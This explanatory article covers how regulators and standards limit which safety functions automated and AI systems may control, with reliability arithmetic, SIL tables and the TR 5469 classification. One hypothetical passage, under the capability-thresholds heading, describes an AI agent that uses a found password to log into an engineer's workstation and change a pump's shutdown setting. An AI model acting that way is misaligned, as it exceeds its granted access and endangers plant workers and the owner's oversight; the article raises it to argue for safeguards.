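# Limits on what automated systems may control in safety-critical roles

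## What does it mean to bar an automated system from a function?

Safety authorities in nuclear power, aviation, shipping, medicine, heavy industry and the armed forces limit what automated systems may control, often by function, meaning a particular job such as shutting down a reactor or steering a ship. A function restriction limits which functions an automated system may control, regardless of the system's general ability. Few function restrictions are outright bans, and they range from binding law to advice that an operator is free to ignore.

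Suppose the owner of a nuclear power station has bought one piece of learned software, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that engineers wrote by hand. The owner wants it to forecast which turbine parts need maintenance, advise the operators in the control room, and decide when to trip the reactor, which means shutting it down at once. All three jobs resemble uses in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

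The regulators see room for the forecasting, provided that the owner manages its side effects. They also see room for the control-room adviser, but would expect the owner to identify the existing standards for control rooms and software, work out where they do not fit AI, and address the gaps by other means. They are much more doubtful about letting AI trip the reactor, although they do not explicitly forbid it. They write that in some applications the consequences of failure may be so high that an owner would find AI very hard to justify, and that no method yet exists for calculating how often an AI component will fail. An owner who must show that the trip works almost every time, but cannot calculate how often the software will fail, has little evidence to offer a regulator. In practice, this bars AI from tripping the reactor until someone develops better ways of verifying it, which the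 regulators think possible.

The software has the same ability in all three jobs, so a capability threshold would treat them the same way. Such a threshold is a level of general or dangerous ability at which extra duties apply to an AI model, whatever people use it for. Someone tests the model itself, for instance on whether it could help a person build a weapon. Under a function restriction, the regulator considers the job and what happens if it goes wrong. A crude program in charge of the trip therefore gets more scrutiny than a far more capable one that drafts maintenance schedules. Both kinds of rule can apply to one model at the same time.

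### Control, protection, automation and autonomy

A station or chemical works normally has separate automatic systems for control and protection. The control system keeps the process within its normal range, and the protection system brings the process to a safe state when normal control fails. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) describes two main protective devices in its guidance for major-hazard sites. A trip shuts equipment down when a measurement such as pressure passes a set point. An interlock blocks an action that could start an accident, whether an operator or the control system attempts it.

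HSE expects the protection system to be sufficiently independent of the control system. If both relied on one pressure sensor and it stuck at a normal reading, the control system would keep raising the pressure and the trip would never fire. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several supposedly independent channels at once. Shared power supplies, wiring routes and maintenance procedures can also produce it, so HSE asks designers to account for them. The separation a site needs depends on its hazard. In its guidance on small non-power facilities, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepts that most of them can pose an acceptably small risk without separating reactor protection from other subsystems.

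A conventional protection system shuts down a nuclear reactor without human approval, so the plant's owner already trusts a machine with that function. The Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators class such a system as automation, meaning that it performs a specific task by rules fixed in advance. They reserve the word "autonomy" for the ability to respond to situations that nobody programmed or foresaw before deployment. They distinguish both terms from AI, since a system may be autonomous without AI and much AI only supports human decisions. For example, a maintenance forecaster that uses machine learning has no autonomy if people decide what to do with its forecasts.

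Learned software is often harder for people to check than conventional equipment. The regulators observe that reactor operators can memorise the logic circuits of conventional equipment and notice when a circuit misbehaves, whereas many AI systems give their users little information about how an input led to an output.

Machines have performed life-critical functions for decades. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022) lists typical uses of its main safety standard, including emergency shutdown systems, gas burner controls, railway signalling, medical devices and the dynamic positioning systems that control a ship's movement. The dispute is over which machines may perform such functions, and on what evidence.

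A loosely worded ban on "AI" can cover more than intended. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the lead cyber-security agencies of the United States and Australia, wrote joint guidance with partner agencies on AI in operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. They classify ladder logic, the simple hand-written programs of factory controllers, and a class of existing safety systems as AI that does not learn. Under that definition, a ban on AI in safety roles would remove equipment that has worked reliably for years. The agencies avoid this problem by focusing mainly on machine learning, large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) and AI agents.

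### The forms a limit takes

An outright ban gives the system no part in the function. The agencies come closest to one in their guidance when they write that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT). This is only advice, and "almost certainly" allows for exceptions.

Under an advice-only limit, the software may read data and make recommendations but has no means of acting on the plant. CISA and ASD's ACSC describe a maintenance forecaster with read-only access to plant data, whose output goes to the people who schedule repairs. Advice can still do damage. The nuclear regulators imagine an AI system that studies turbine records and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then trips unnecessarily more often, each turbine trip can trip the reactor, and the protection system has to act more often than its designers intended. The rate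 of failed trips equals the rate of demands multiplied by the chance of failure on each demand. If the protection system itself is unchanged and fails once in 1,000 demands, but poor maintenance raises the demands from one a year to two, the expected interval between failed trips falls from 1,000 years to 500.

Requiring human approval is a less strict limit, which lets the software prepare an action but not carry it out until a person approves. Engineers call this having a human in the loop. Software might propose a new pump setting, which an engineer reviews through the site's ordinary change procedure before anyone applies it. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to limit AI's active control of operational technology without a human in the loop.

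With human supervision, or a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. An ordinary temperature controller, for example, adjusts the heating continuously, and an alarm calls the operator if the temperature drifts. If the person does nothing, the action goes ahead, whereas a system with a human in the loop would wait. The person supervising may have very little time to notice that an action is wrong.

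Bounded authority limits the range of the system's actions. The nuclear regulators suggest placing conventional equipment around an AI component to restrict its inputs and outputs. For example, an AI controller could choose a coolant flow while a simple fixed-rule device blocks any value outside a range that engineers have shown to be safe. Because the device enforces the limits, nobody has to prove that the AI always chooses well. The method depends on the whole permitted range being safe, which is easier to establish for a flow rate than for a decision about whether to shut down.

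A system may also have permission to act only in an emergency. The most familiar case is the conventional trip, which has no part in running the plant and acts only when a measurement crosses a set limit. Designers accept giving the system authority when the danger is greatest because the action is simple, the rule is fixed, and a person might respond too late.

### How severity sets the failure rate

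A safety function is an action that must work to prevent or limit harm, and the worse the possible harm, the more rarely it may fail. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control and protection equipment working correctly. An engineer who follows it estimates the risk without the safety function, decides what risk is tolerable, and calculates from the two how much the function must reduce the risk. In an example from IEC, an unprotected hazard would kill one person about every 10 years. A safety function that cuts the risk by a factor of 80 extends the interval to about 800 years, but to do so it must fail no more than about once in every 80 times it is needed.

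The standard sorts such requirements into four grades, the safety integrity levels (SILs). *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector* (Fowler, 2022) gives the range of permitted failure for each level, and IEC gives the matching risk reductions. Engineers use the per-demand figures for functions that act no more than about once a year, and the per-hour figures for those that act more often or continuously.

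| SIL | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Risk reduction (per-demand functions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10,000 to 100,000 times |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 100 to 1,000 times |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10 to 100 times |

The factor of 80 falls in SIL 1. Both IEC and Fowler insist that a SIL belongs to a safety function, not to a component. In IEC's example of a complete requirement, a particular valve must open in 2 seconds when the pressure in a vessel rises to 2.6 bar, at SIL 2 with a risk reduction of 150. The sensor, the logic and the valve all contribute to the result. Asking whether an AI model "is SIL 2" therefore makes no sense until someone has said what the model is supposed to do, and with what other equipment.

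Fowler also shows why a low failure rate is not enough. He writes the reduction that a safety function really achieves as

actual reduction = maximum reduction − loss − corruption

The maximum is what the function would achieve if it never failed. If that is too little, people remain in danger even when the function is perfectly reliable. Loss is the effect if the function does not act when needed. Corruption is the effect if it acts wrongly, for instance at the wrong time, which is a risk that installing the function creates.

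People can also perform safety functions, within limits. In *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, the regulator HSE credits an operator's response to an alarm with cutting risk by a factor of up to 10, the lowest point on the SIL scale. Elsewhere HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails on about one demand in 10, and on one in 100 at best. These are planning assumptions, not measurements of any particular control room, but they help explain why designers give the most demanding functions to equipment.

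*AC 25.1309-1B*, a US Federal Aviation Administration circular on the systems of large aeroplanes, bases how often a failure may occur on its effects. A failure that significantly reduces safety margins may occur about once in 100,000 flight hours, and one that could kill a small number of people about once in 10 million. A catastrophic failure, which would kill two or more people and usually destroy the aircraft, may occur about once in a billion flight hours. In addition, no single failure, however unlikely, may cause a catastrophe.

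At a rate of one in a billion per flight hour, a thousand aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years would accumulate 90 million hours and have roughly a 9 per cent chance of seeing a given catastrophic failure even once. Nobody can demonstrate such a rate by testing alone, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Engineers instead combine failure data for individual parts with analysis of how the parts could fail together. For complex functions, where nobody can test every state, the FAA also accepts a disciplined process for finding and correcting errors in requirements, design and implementation, with more rigour required for more severe failures. An AI component whose failure probability cannot be calculated leaves this reasoning incomplete.

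### Who sets the limits, and whom they bind

The FAA's binding US rule, *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024), defines an "extremely improbable" failure as one that nobody expects to occur during the total operational life of all aeroplanes of a type. The figure of one in a billion appears only in the non-binding circular, where the FAA calls it a guideline. A manufacturer that meets it has some evidence of compliance, though not necessarily enough.

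Standards bodies such as IEC and IEEE, an engineers' professional association, cannot compel anyone to follow their standards, but a regulator can make a standard legally binding. The NRC's *Acceptance Criteria and Guidelines for Instrumentation and Control Systems Important to Safety* cites a US regulation that incorporates the standard IEEE 603-1991 by reference. This gives legal force to the standard's clauses on adequate separation between protection and control functions, which the NRC applies to all instrumentation and control systems under its plan for reviewing nuclear plants. Standards usually gain force less directly. IEC notes that safety regulators treat international standards as accepted good practice, so a company that departs from one should expect to explain why.

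Much of the recent writing on AI is not binding. The three nuclear regulators state that their joint paper sets out neither requirements nor guidance. CISA and ASD's ACSC describe every action in their guidance as voluntary and add that the guidance does not override existing legal duties. An operator that let an LLM decide when to shut down a pump would breach neither document, but it might well breach its industry's safety law.

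Armed forces set limits by internal directive, which binds their own personnel but not other states. Developers set them through product design and through licence terms, which bind only the customers who accept them. Buyers can also seek contract terms of their own. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to negotiate for details of any AI in the equipment they buy and for control over when its AI features are switched on or off.

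## Why limit by function and not by overall capability?

Safety authorities limit systems by function because the harm a system can do depends on what it controls. The Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators give the example of a computer-vision program that monitors for fire in an auxiliary building with no safety role. An operator might be tempted to install the same program in a room that holds safety equipment. Its capabilities would not change, but a missed fire could destroy equipment that the plant needs in an accident. The program might also miss more fires, because the new room differs from the places where it was trained.

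The regulators sort uses of AI by how much a failure would matter and how far the AI acts without human involvement. They see the most room for flexibility where both are low. Neither measures how capable the software is in general.

Engineers decide how rarely a whole system may fail based on the harm it could cause, then divide the permitted failures among its parts. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) applies this method to learned software that detects a particular kind of sign. It derives a required detection probability of at least 0.9998, or no more than two misses in 10,000, and this requirement would be the same for a more capable model.

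Some targets are far stricter. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) mention a processor for urban trains whose probability of failure must stay below one in a trillion per hour. The tolerable rate is partly a choice about which risks to accept. Littlewood and Strigini also note that military systems often have looser safety requirements than similar civil ones, because protecting a crew from an enemy takes sophisticated technology, which conflicts with the simple design that protects the crew from faults.

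A system's failure rate depends partly on where people use it, so general ability alone does not establish that rate. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines software that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. A test on 900 cats and 100 dogs would show an accuracy of 94 per cent, and a test with the numbers reversed would show 86 per cent. In Germany, which has about four cats for every three dogs, the true figure would be 90.7 per cent. Both tests measure accuracy correctly, but on a different mixture of animals from the one the customer will meet. Littlewood and Strigini found the same difficulty with conventional software. The same operating system could be much more reliable at one site than at another, and nobody knew how to calculate its reliability at the second site from its reliability at the first.

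### How much testing would prove the rate?

Suppose engineers run a system for T hours and see no failure. If the system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of such a clean run is e^(−λT). To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below λ, the engineers need a run so long that a system as bad as λ would survive it only 5 per cent of the time:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = −ln(0.05)/λ ≈ 3/λ

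For aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, T is about 3 × 10⁹ hours, or some 342,000 years. For a protection system that is allowed to fail once in 10,000 demands, engineers count demands instead of hours and need about 30,000 in a row without a failure.

These figures are minimums. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) uses the same rule for machine-learned software that detects objects with a laser scanner, and requires the full number of independent tests for each operating condition. A single failure raises the number of tests required.

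A simulator that runs one demand a minute would complete the 30,000 demands in about three weeks, while a reactor that needs to trip once a year would take 30,000 years to produce them in service. The three billion hours are much harder to accumulate, since even 10,000 copies running at once would need 34 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993), two NASA researchers, looked for ways around the problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than one in a billion per hour. A single copy would take 1.14 million years on average to fail. Repairing the software as faults appear does not help enough, because the remaining faults appear more and more rarely. Extending the trend from six experimental programs, they estimated that finding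 the last fault alone would take 45,000 to 680,000 years. They allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely and that can be tested much faster than real time. Simulated reactor trips are feasible for much the same reason.

Engineers might instead have several teams write the same program and use the majority output. If each of three versions fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so even versions that share no code tend to fail on the same ones. Three neural networks trained on similar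 data might also tend to fail on the same inputs.

Littlewood and Strigini also calculated how much confidence a failure-free record alone can justify. With no earlier evidence, after T hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is T/(T + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, there is an even chance of a further 1,000, but only about one chance in a million of a further billion. Stronger confidence requires other evidence, such as mathematical proof or the record of similar products. They examined this evidence too and judged that, even combined, it fell short of the most extreme reliability targets.

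The usual measures of general ability use failure rates far above such targets. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, based on how long a skilled person would take. It also reports an 80 per cent horizon, the shorter length at which the model fails one task in five. Even SIL 1, the least demanding safety integrity level, permits at most half that failure rate, and a rate of one in 10,000 is 2,000 times stricter. The comparison is rough, since most failed tasks would harm nobody. Still, a longer 80 per cent horizon means that a newer model can handle longer tasks at the same failure rate. It will presumably do better on short tasks, but a flawless score on 300 of them would support a claim of only about one failure in 100.

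### What has changed since 1993

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and accepted that much cheaper computing now let engineers simulate very long tests. The main doubts were now whether the simulator behaves like the real plant and whether the program that checks the outputs can detect a wrong one. The strictest claim that anyone can support depends on the system and on the evidence that people can collect about it. They therefore rejected a common reading of their earlier paper, that nobody can ever support a claim stricter than about one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands.

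Some requirements had since become stricter. Littlewood and Strigini report that the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, needed a failure probability of one in ten million per demand, while the EPR, a later reactor design proposed for the UK, needed one in a billion. At one simulated demand a minute, demonstrating the EPR figure would take about 5,700 years of testing without a failure, or nearly six years on a thousand simulators.

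The simple formula also assumes that the tests are independent. A thousand video frames from one foggy morning may amount to little more than a single test of fog. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) studied a nuclear protection system and found that this assumption can make the results extremely optimistic. Their method lets assessors include doubts about independence in the calculation. In a companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), they found that each failure during testing significantly increases the further testing needed to support a claim.

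Several researchers are trying to make tests of learned systems resemble real use. Wiesbrock proposes a detailed model of the operating environment that assigns a probability to each condition. Testers draw cases from the model at random and can work out how many they need to support a given claim. In his example, automatic train operation, the model covers conditions such as weather, track and signals. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes separate failure estimates for different situations, which assessors update as evidence accumulates. Both methods depend on how well the environment is described, and the tests will not include an event that nobody thought of.

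Given this work, the nuclear regulators' statement that "no method exists to quantify the failure probability" of an AI component is too strong if read literally. If a network never changes and its tests accurately represent the demands it will meet, 30,000 demands without a failure put an upper limit on its failure rate, just as they would for any other software. But the regulators have good reasons to doubt both conditions. Many AI systems adapt to new data, so old test results can quickly stop applying, and developers struggle to show that a system will perform as well outside the laboratory as in it. The regulators also think that most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to give significant assurance, which is one reason they suggest placing conventional equipment around the AI.

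Nobody proves a rate of one failure in a billion hours for conventional software either, which weakens any demand that AI alone should meet that target by testing. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, confirm that Western aviation regulators rely on the quality of the development process instead. Bishop and colleagues prefer the approach of the UK's nuclear regulator, which asks for good development practice and also for independent checks that include statistical testing. The two kinds of software are still not equivalent, because machine learning undermines the mature methods that engineers use to check conventional programs against their requirements.

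Even a careful assessment may be wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, shows how much this possibility matters. Suppose that 90 per cent of newly certified airliner models have an accident on at most one flight in ten million, as their makers claim, but that 10 per cent have one on every hundredth flight. A passenger who boards a new model and knows nothing else about it accepts a risk of

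0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

or about one in 1,000. Almost all of the risk comes from the cases where the assessment was wrong, and improving the claimed figure from one in ten million to one in a billion would make no noticeable difference.

Strigini recommends separate evidence for a weaker claim that would still hold if the main claim failed. If this evidence showed that even the bad models crash no more than once in 10,000 flights, the passenger's risk would fall to about one in 100,000. A simple device that blocks an AI component's most dangerous outputs can provide such evidence, because the device's reliability does not depend on anyone's judgement of the AI.

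### A machine may be safer than the person it replaces

A strict limit can do harm if it keeps out a machine that would make fewer mistakes than people do. Littlewood and Strigini raised this possibility for robotic surgery in 1993. Human surgeons fail fairly often, so a moderately dependable robot might reduce the risk, and it might also perform operations that no surgeon could. The nuclear regulators describe a similar case involving a glove box, a sealed container in which workers handle radioactive material through built-in gloves. If an AI system did this work, the chance of it damaging the container might be negligible compared with the benefit of keeping people away from the radiation. The regulators accept that AI may be justifiable where its safety benefit clearly outweighs the risk of failure.

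The objection is strongest where human performance is poor. By the formula above, about 30 representative demands without a failure would give 95 per cent confidence that a machine fails less often than one time in ten, which is HSE's planning figure for an operator. A regulator who required evidence of one failure in 10,000 before letting the machine replace the operator would be holding it to a far higher standard than the person. The objection does not apply to a reactor trip, because conventional equipment already does that job and the AI would have to improve on it.

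In other roles, human performance is a high standard to match. US drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles. Bishop and colleagues report that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. Assessors who were already 90 per cent confident that the car was a hundred times safer than the target would still need 69 million miles. The human death rate is also an average that includes bad drivers, so a car that only matched it would be less safe than a careful driver.

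Bishop and colleagues propose expanding a system's use gradually as it builds a safety record. Before a new system starts work, its owner might be able to justify only a modest claim, for example that a small fleet has a 90 per cent chance of completing the next year without an accident. If the year passes safely, the owner can justify a longer period or a larger fleet. A regulator would then not have to choose between banning the system permanently and allowing it everywhere at once. This approach suits vehicles, which gain experience on every trip, much better than emergency systems, which may go years without being needed in a real emergency.

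A machine that makes fewer errors on average than the people it replaces can still make a large accident more likely. An operator's misreading of a gauge usually affects one plant, but a hidden fault in software shared by ten plants can affect all of them. The nuclear regulators mention this common-cause failure as a risk of installing an AI system at several reactors. An owner considering replacing people with a machine should therefore compare the worst accidents as well as the average number of errors.

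### Advice can become control

Functions also affect one another. In the turbine example from the nuclear regulators, software that only advised on maintenance caused extra reactor trips, although it was not connected to the trip system. A rule barring AI from tripping the reactor would not have prevented this.

Advice can also become control if people stop checking it. The regulators warn that staff who find an AI system usually right may do this, and then no longer act as a backup. Suppose one in 1,000 of the software's recommendations is dangerous, and a reviewer catches nine out of ten of these. One recommendation in 10,000 then leads to a dangerous action at the plant. If the reviewer comes to approve everything, the rate rises to one in 1,000, and the software is in effect making the decisions even though it is still officially an adviser.

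This is a serious objection to rules that only list forbidden functions. A better rule would require the assessor to trace each output to the equipment it could affect and judge the software by the worst plausible result. The nuclear regulators take this approach when they discuss AI that helps people design or maintain safety systems. People have time to check its output before acting on it, but an error they miss could significantly affect safety, so the regulators call for robust checking. In the turbine case, the owner could estimate how many extra trips each reduction in maintenance would cause, and refuse any reduction that placed too many demands on the protection system.

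One drawback of this method is that software that looks like an office tool may need a safety assessment. Another is that the method only covers the ways the software could affect safety that the assessor can foresee. A program that forecasts maintenance and has one type of output has few of them, but a general-purpose agent that can write programs and use other people's accounts may have a great many.

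### What capability thresholds catch

Suppose a plant gives such an agent access to its office network so that it can draft maintenance schedules. The agent finds a stored password, logs in to an engineer's workstation and changes the pressure at which a pump shuts down. The plant never assigned the agent that function, so it never assessed whether the agent could perform it safely. A function restriction might prohibit the change, but unless something in the network blocked the attempt, the owner would learn of it only afterwards.

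A capability threshold applies earlier, when the developer is building or releasing the model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce any large-scale risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. The amount of computing is only a rough guide to ability, and the Act allows a developer to contest the classification.

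Developers have also written their own thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, sets levels of dangerous ability in areas such as biology and cyber security, and calls for stronger safeguards at each level. A test of whether a model can break into computer networks is directly relevant to the agent in the plant, even if the developer doesn't know about the plant. The plant's owner would find it hard to run such a test and could not change the model's training in response to the result.

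A capability threshold does little to help decide whether a model may trip a reactor. A small neural network built only for that purpose would take far fewer than 10²⁵ operations to train, and a model that passed every test for dangerous abilities might still fail to trip the reactor one time in 50 when it should. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) examines how methods from traditional critical systems, such as aircraft flight control, could support the developers' frameworks.

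In a later paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue that attention has shifted from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI" and should shift back. Their case is strong for a network that controls one valve, because an engineer can list everything the valve might do and protect the plant against each possibility. The owner of a general-purpose agent cannot make such a list and has to rely partly on what the developer learned about the model before selling it.

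## How do general safety standards treat learned systems?

An engineer who wants a neural network to perform a safety function in a factory or chemical plant would normally start with IEC 61508. The current edition, from 2010, neither forbids learned software nor explains how to approve it. Standards bodies, cyber-security agencies and the EU have since published more on AI in such roles. Of these publications, only the EU's AI Act is binding law, and even it does not ban AI from safety functions.

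### A single line in IEC 61508

Part 3 of IEC 61508 contains tables of software design techniques, with a recommendation for each technique at each safety integrity level (SIL). The table on software architecture has one line for AI, called "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) reports that this line advises against AI at SIL 2 and above. According to *AI at work* (2021), the standard makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1.

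This line advises against AI but does not ban it. Lundteigen explains in *Functional Safety and IEC 61508* that "not recommended" in the standard's tables means strong advice against a technique, which a designer may still use with a justification. The line also covers only the use of AI to correct faults. Part 7 of the same standard is more favourable and, as *AI at work* points out, describes AI as a very efficient way to predict, correct and control faults.

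The reasons behind the advice still apply to learned software in general. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* lists these reasons, which are that AI can make it harder to show that software meets its specification, contains no design faults, behaves predictably, and is simple enough to understand and test. A neural network that performs the safety function itself raises the same problems with more at stake, so the fact that the advice covers only fault correction does little to justify using one at SIL 3.

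The same paper found equally strict advice in standards based on IEC 61508 for railways, process plants and machinery. The exception in 2022 was ISO 26262, for road vehicles, which did not mention AI. The paper treats this omission as permission to use it. An engineer at the chip maker Analog Devices, in *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, suggests instead that carmakers should in theory fall back on IEC 61508. The railway sector may soon relax its position slightly. A planned amendment to its software standard, described in iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, would acknowledge the potential of machine learning in areas that are not safety-critical.

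### Usage levels and technology classes

In January 2024 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, a technical report that provides information but sets no binding requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the identical text as a national standard that June.

The drafters sort each use of AI on two scales. The first is the usage level, which depends on the AI's role in relation to the safety function.

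| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and able to make the function's decisions automatically |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but unable to make those decisions, as with a diagnostic |
| B1 | Only a tool for developing the safety system, where the resulting function can decide automatically |
| B2 | Only a tool for developing the safety system, where the resulting function cannot decide automatically |
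| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
| D | Outside the safety function, and separated well enough to have no effect on it |

An AI assistant that writes code for a conventional emergency stop would probably fall under B1. The assistant has no connection to the finished machine, but a mistake in the code it writes could prevent the machine from shutting down.

The second scale, technology class, depends on whether engineers have methods for making the technology safe enough. In class I, they can develop and review it under existing functional safety standards. In class II, those standards cover only part of what is needed, but engineers can identify additional requirements and methods that cover the rest. In class III, no known methods would be sufficient.

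Learned software can belong to class I if people can understand what it has learned. Suppose a program stops a machine when a weighted sum of temperature and pressure becomes too high, and a learning algorithm chose the weights. An engineer can read the weights, compare them with the physics of the machine, and treat the program like any other. A deep neural network may have millions of weights, which nobody can check one by one, so the drafters expect it to fall in class II or III. The ordinary software libraries that run the network can still be in class I.

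The two scales together produce these recommendations:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2 and C | Apply existing functional safety standards | Apply existing standards, plus additional requirements suited to the use | No adequate methods known in 2024 |
| D | Apply existing standards | Apply existing standards | Apply existing standards |

At every level except D, the AI may learn only during development, so that the engineers' test results still apply in service.

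The suggested approach for class II is to examine data collection, training, and the operation of the finished system separately. For each stage, the designer decides which properties matter, chooses methods for achieving them, and sets criteria for accepting the results. The designer then has to argue that meeting all the criteria makes the overall risk acceptable.

### Three uses in one factory

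Suppose a factory owner is considering three AI products for use around a welding robot. The first is an emergency stop, in which a neural network watches the robot through a camera and cuts the power if a person comes too close. The network makes the safety decision itself, so its usage level is A1. It is in class II if the designer can find sufficient additional methods, and in class III otherwise.

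The designer would struggle even to specify what the network must detect. TR 5469 gives the example of a requirement to detect every pedestrian on a road. The designer would then have to define every form a pedestrian might take, including a person in a wheelchair. In the factory, the network might have to recognise a worker who is crouching behind a pallet or carrying a large panel. TR 5469 notes that some existing standards avoid part of this problem by dividing person detection into smaller functions that engineers can test, such as checking whether a given number of pixels return a value within a set tolerance. If the designer still could not find adequate methods, the owner could use a conventional light barrier, which stops the robot when anything interrupts a beam.

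The second product is a diagnostic that looks for faults in a conventional emergency stop and reports them to the maintenance team. It cannot stop the robot or prevent it from stopping, so its level is A2. The drafters add that its importance depends on how much the factory relies on it, which a short calculation can show. If hidden faults develop at a constant rate λ and workers test the stop at intervals of T, the average chance that the stop will fail when needed is about

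λT/2

With one hidden fault per 100 years and a manual test every year, this chance is one in 200, which is within SIL 2 even if the diagnostic never works. Suppose the owner trusts the diagnostic and tests the stop only every five years. If the diagnostic immediately catches nine faults out of ten, the chance falls to one in 400. But if it catches none, the chance rises to one in 40, which is only SIL 1.

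The third product is a scheduler that decides which jobs the robot does and when. Its level is D if it cannot affect the emergency stop in any way. But a schedule that causes more jams would send workers to the robot more often, so the stop would have to act more often. This puts the scheduler in level C, for which the drafters give almost the same example. The owner might return it to level D with a fixed rule that limits which schedules it can produce, if the rule prevents the extra visits.

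If all three products used the same kind of neural network, and nobody had adequate methods for making it safe, the owner could use it only for a scheduler at level D. TR 5469 therefore in effect restricts what technology can be used for when engineers cannot yet show that it is safe, although the report is only advisory.

### What the classification leaves out

André Steimers and Thomas Bömer, of the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, criticised the scheme in *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* while TR 5469 was still a draft. They welcomed much of the draft but objected that the usage levels do not reflect the actual risk from the whole system and its application. A network that stops a robot capable of killing someone has the same level, A1, and the same recommendations as one that stops a small packing machine.

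The published report partly answers this objection. It states that the level of safety a system needs does not depend on whether it contains AI, so a designer would still have to work out the required SIL for each machine. But the recommendations do not show how much more evidence a class II network would need at SIL 3 than at SIL 1.

Steimers and Bömer also found the technology classes circular. The class depends on whether a technology complies with functional safety standards, but the drafters were writing the report because those standards did not cover AI. The class does not depend on the technology's particular features. A designer who learns that a network is in class III knows that nobody has adequate methods for it, but not what makes it unsafe. The same network would move to class II if researchers discovered such methods.

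They suggested that the features discussed in a later chapter of the report would be a better basis for assessment. In the published version, these include the system's transparency, the complexity of its surroundings and its resistance to deliberate attack. The published discussion of readable and unreadable parameters connects class I with a real feature of the technology. The boundary between classes II and III is less clear, because two competent assessors could disagree about whether the available methods are good enough.

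Under standards such as IEC 61508, the SIL determines which measures an engineer must take against software faults. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) argues that this approach can hardly work for machine learning. It proposes that engineers instead write an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that their chosen measures are sufficient for one particular system. The drafters of TR 5469 also mention an assurance case as a way to present the final argument for a class II system.

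An assurance case can take account of the particular robot, the people who work near it and the data used to train the network, but it is harder to assess. Checking whether a designer has taken the measures listed for SIL 2 is fairly straightforward. Judging a new argument requires an assessor who understands both the machine and the learned software, and is willing to reject a weak argument.

### The revision of IEC 61508

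When Steimers and Bömer wrote their article, the planned revision of IEC 61508 was not going to cover AI, but the draft scope of the third edition, which the UK's standards body published as *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, now covers class I software. It also covers class II software if the engineer meets the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469. It does not cover class III software, although engineers could still use SILs for the hardware that runs it.

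Under this draft, a system containing a class II neural network could comply with IEC 61508. The criticism of the classes would then matter more, because an assessor's choice between class II and class III would determine whether the standard covered the software.

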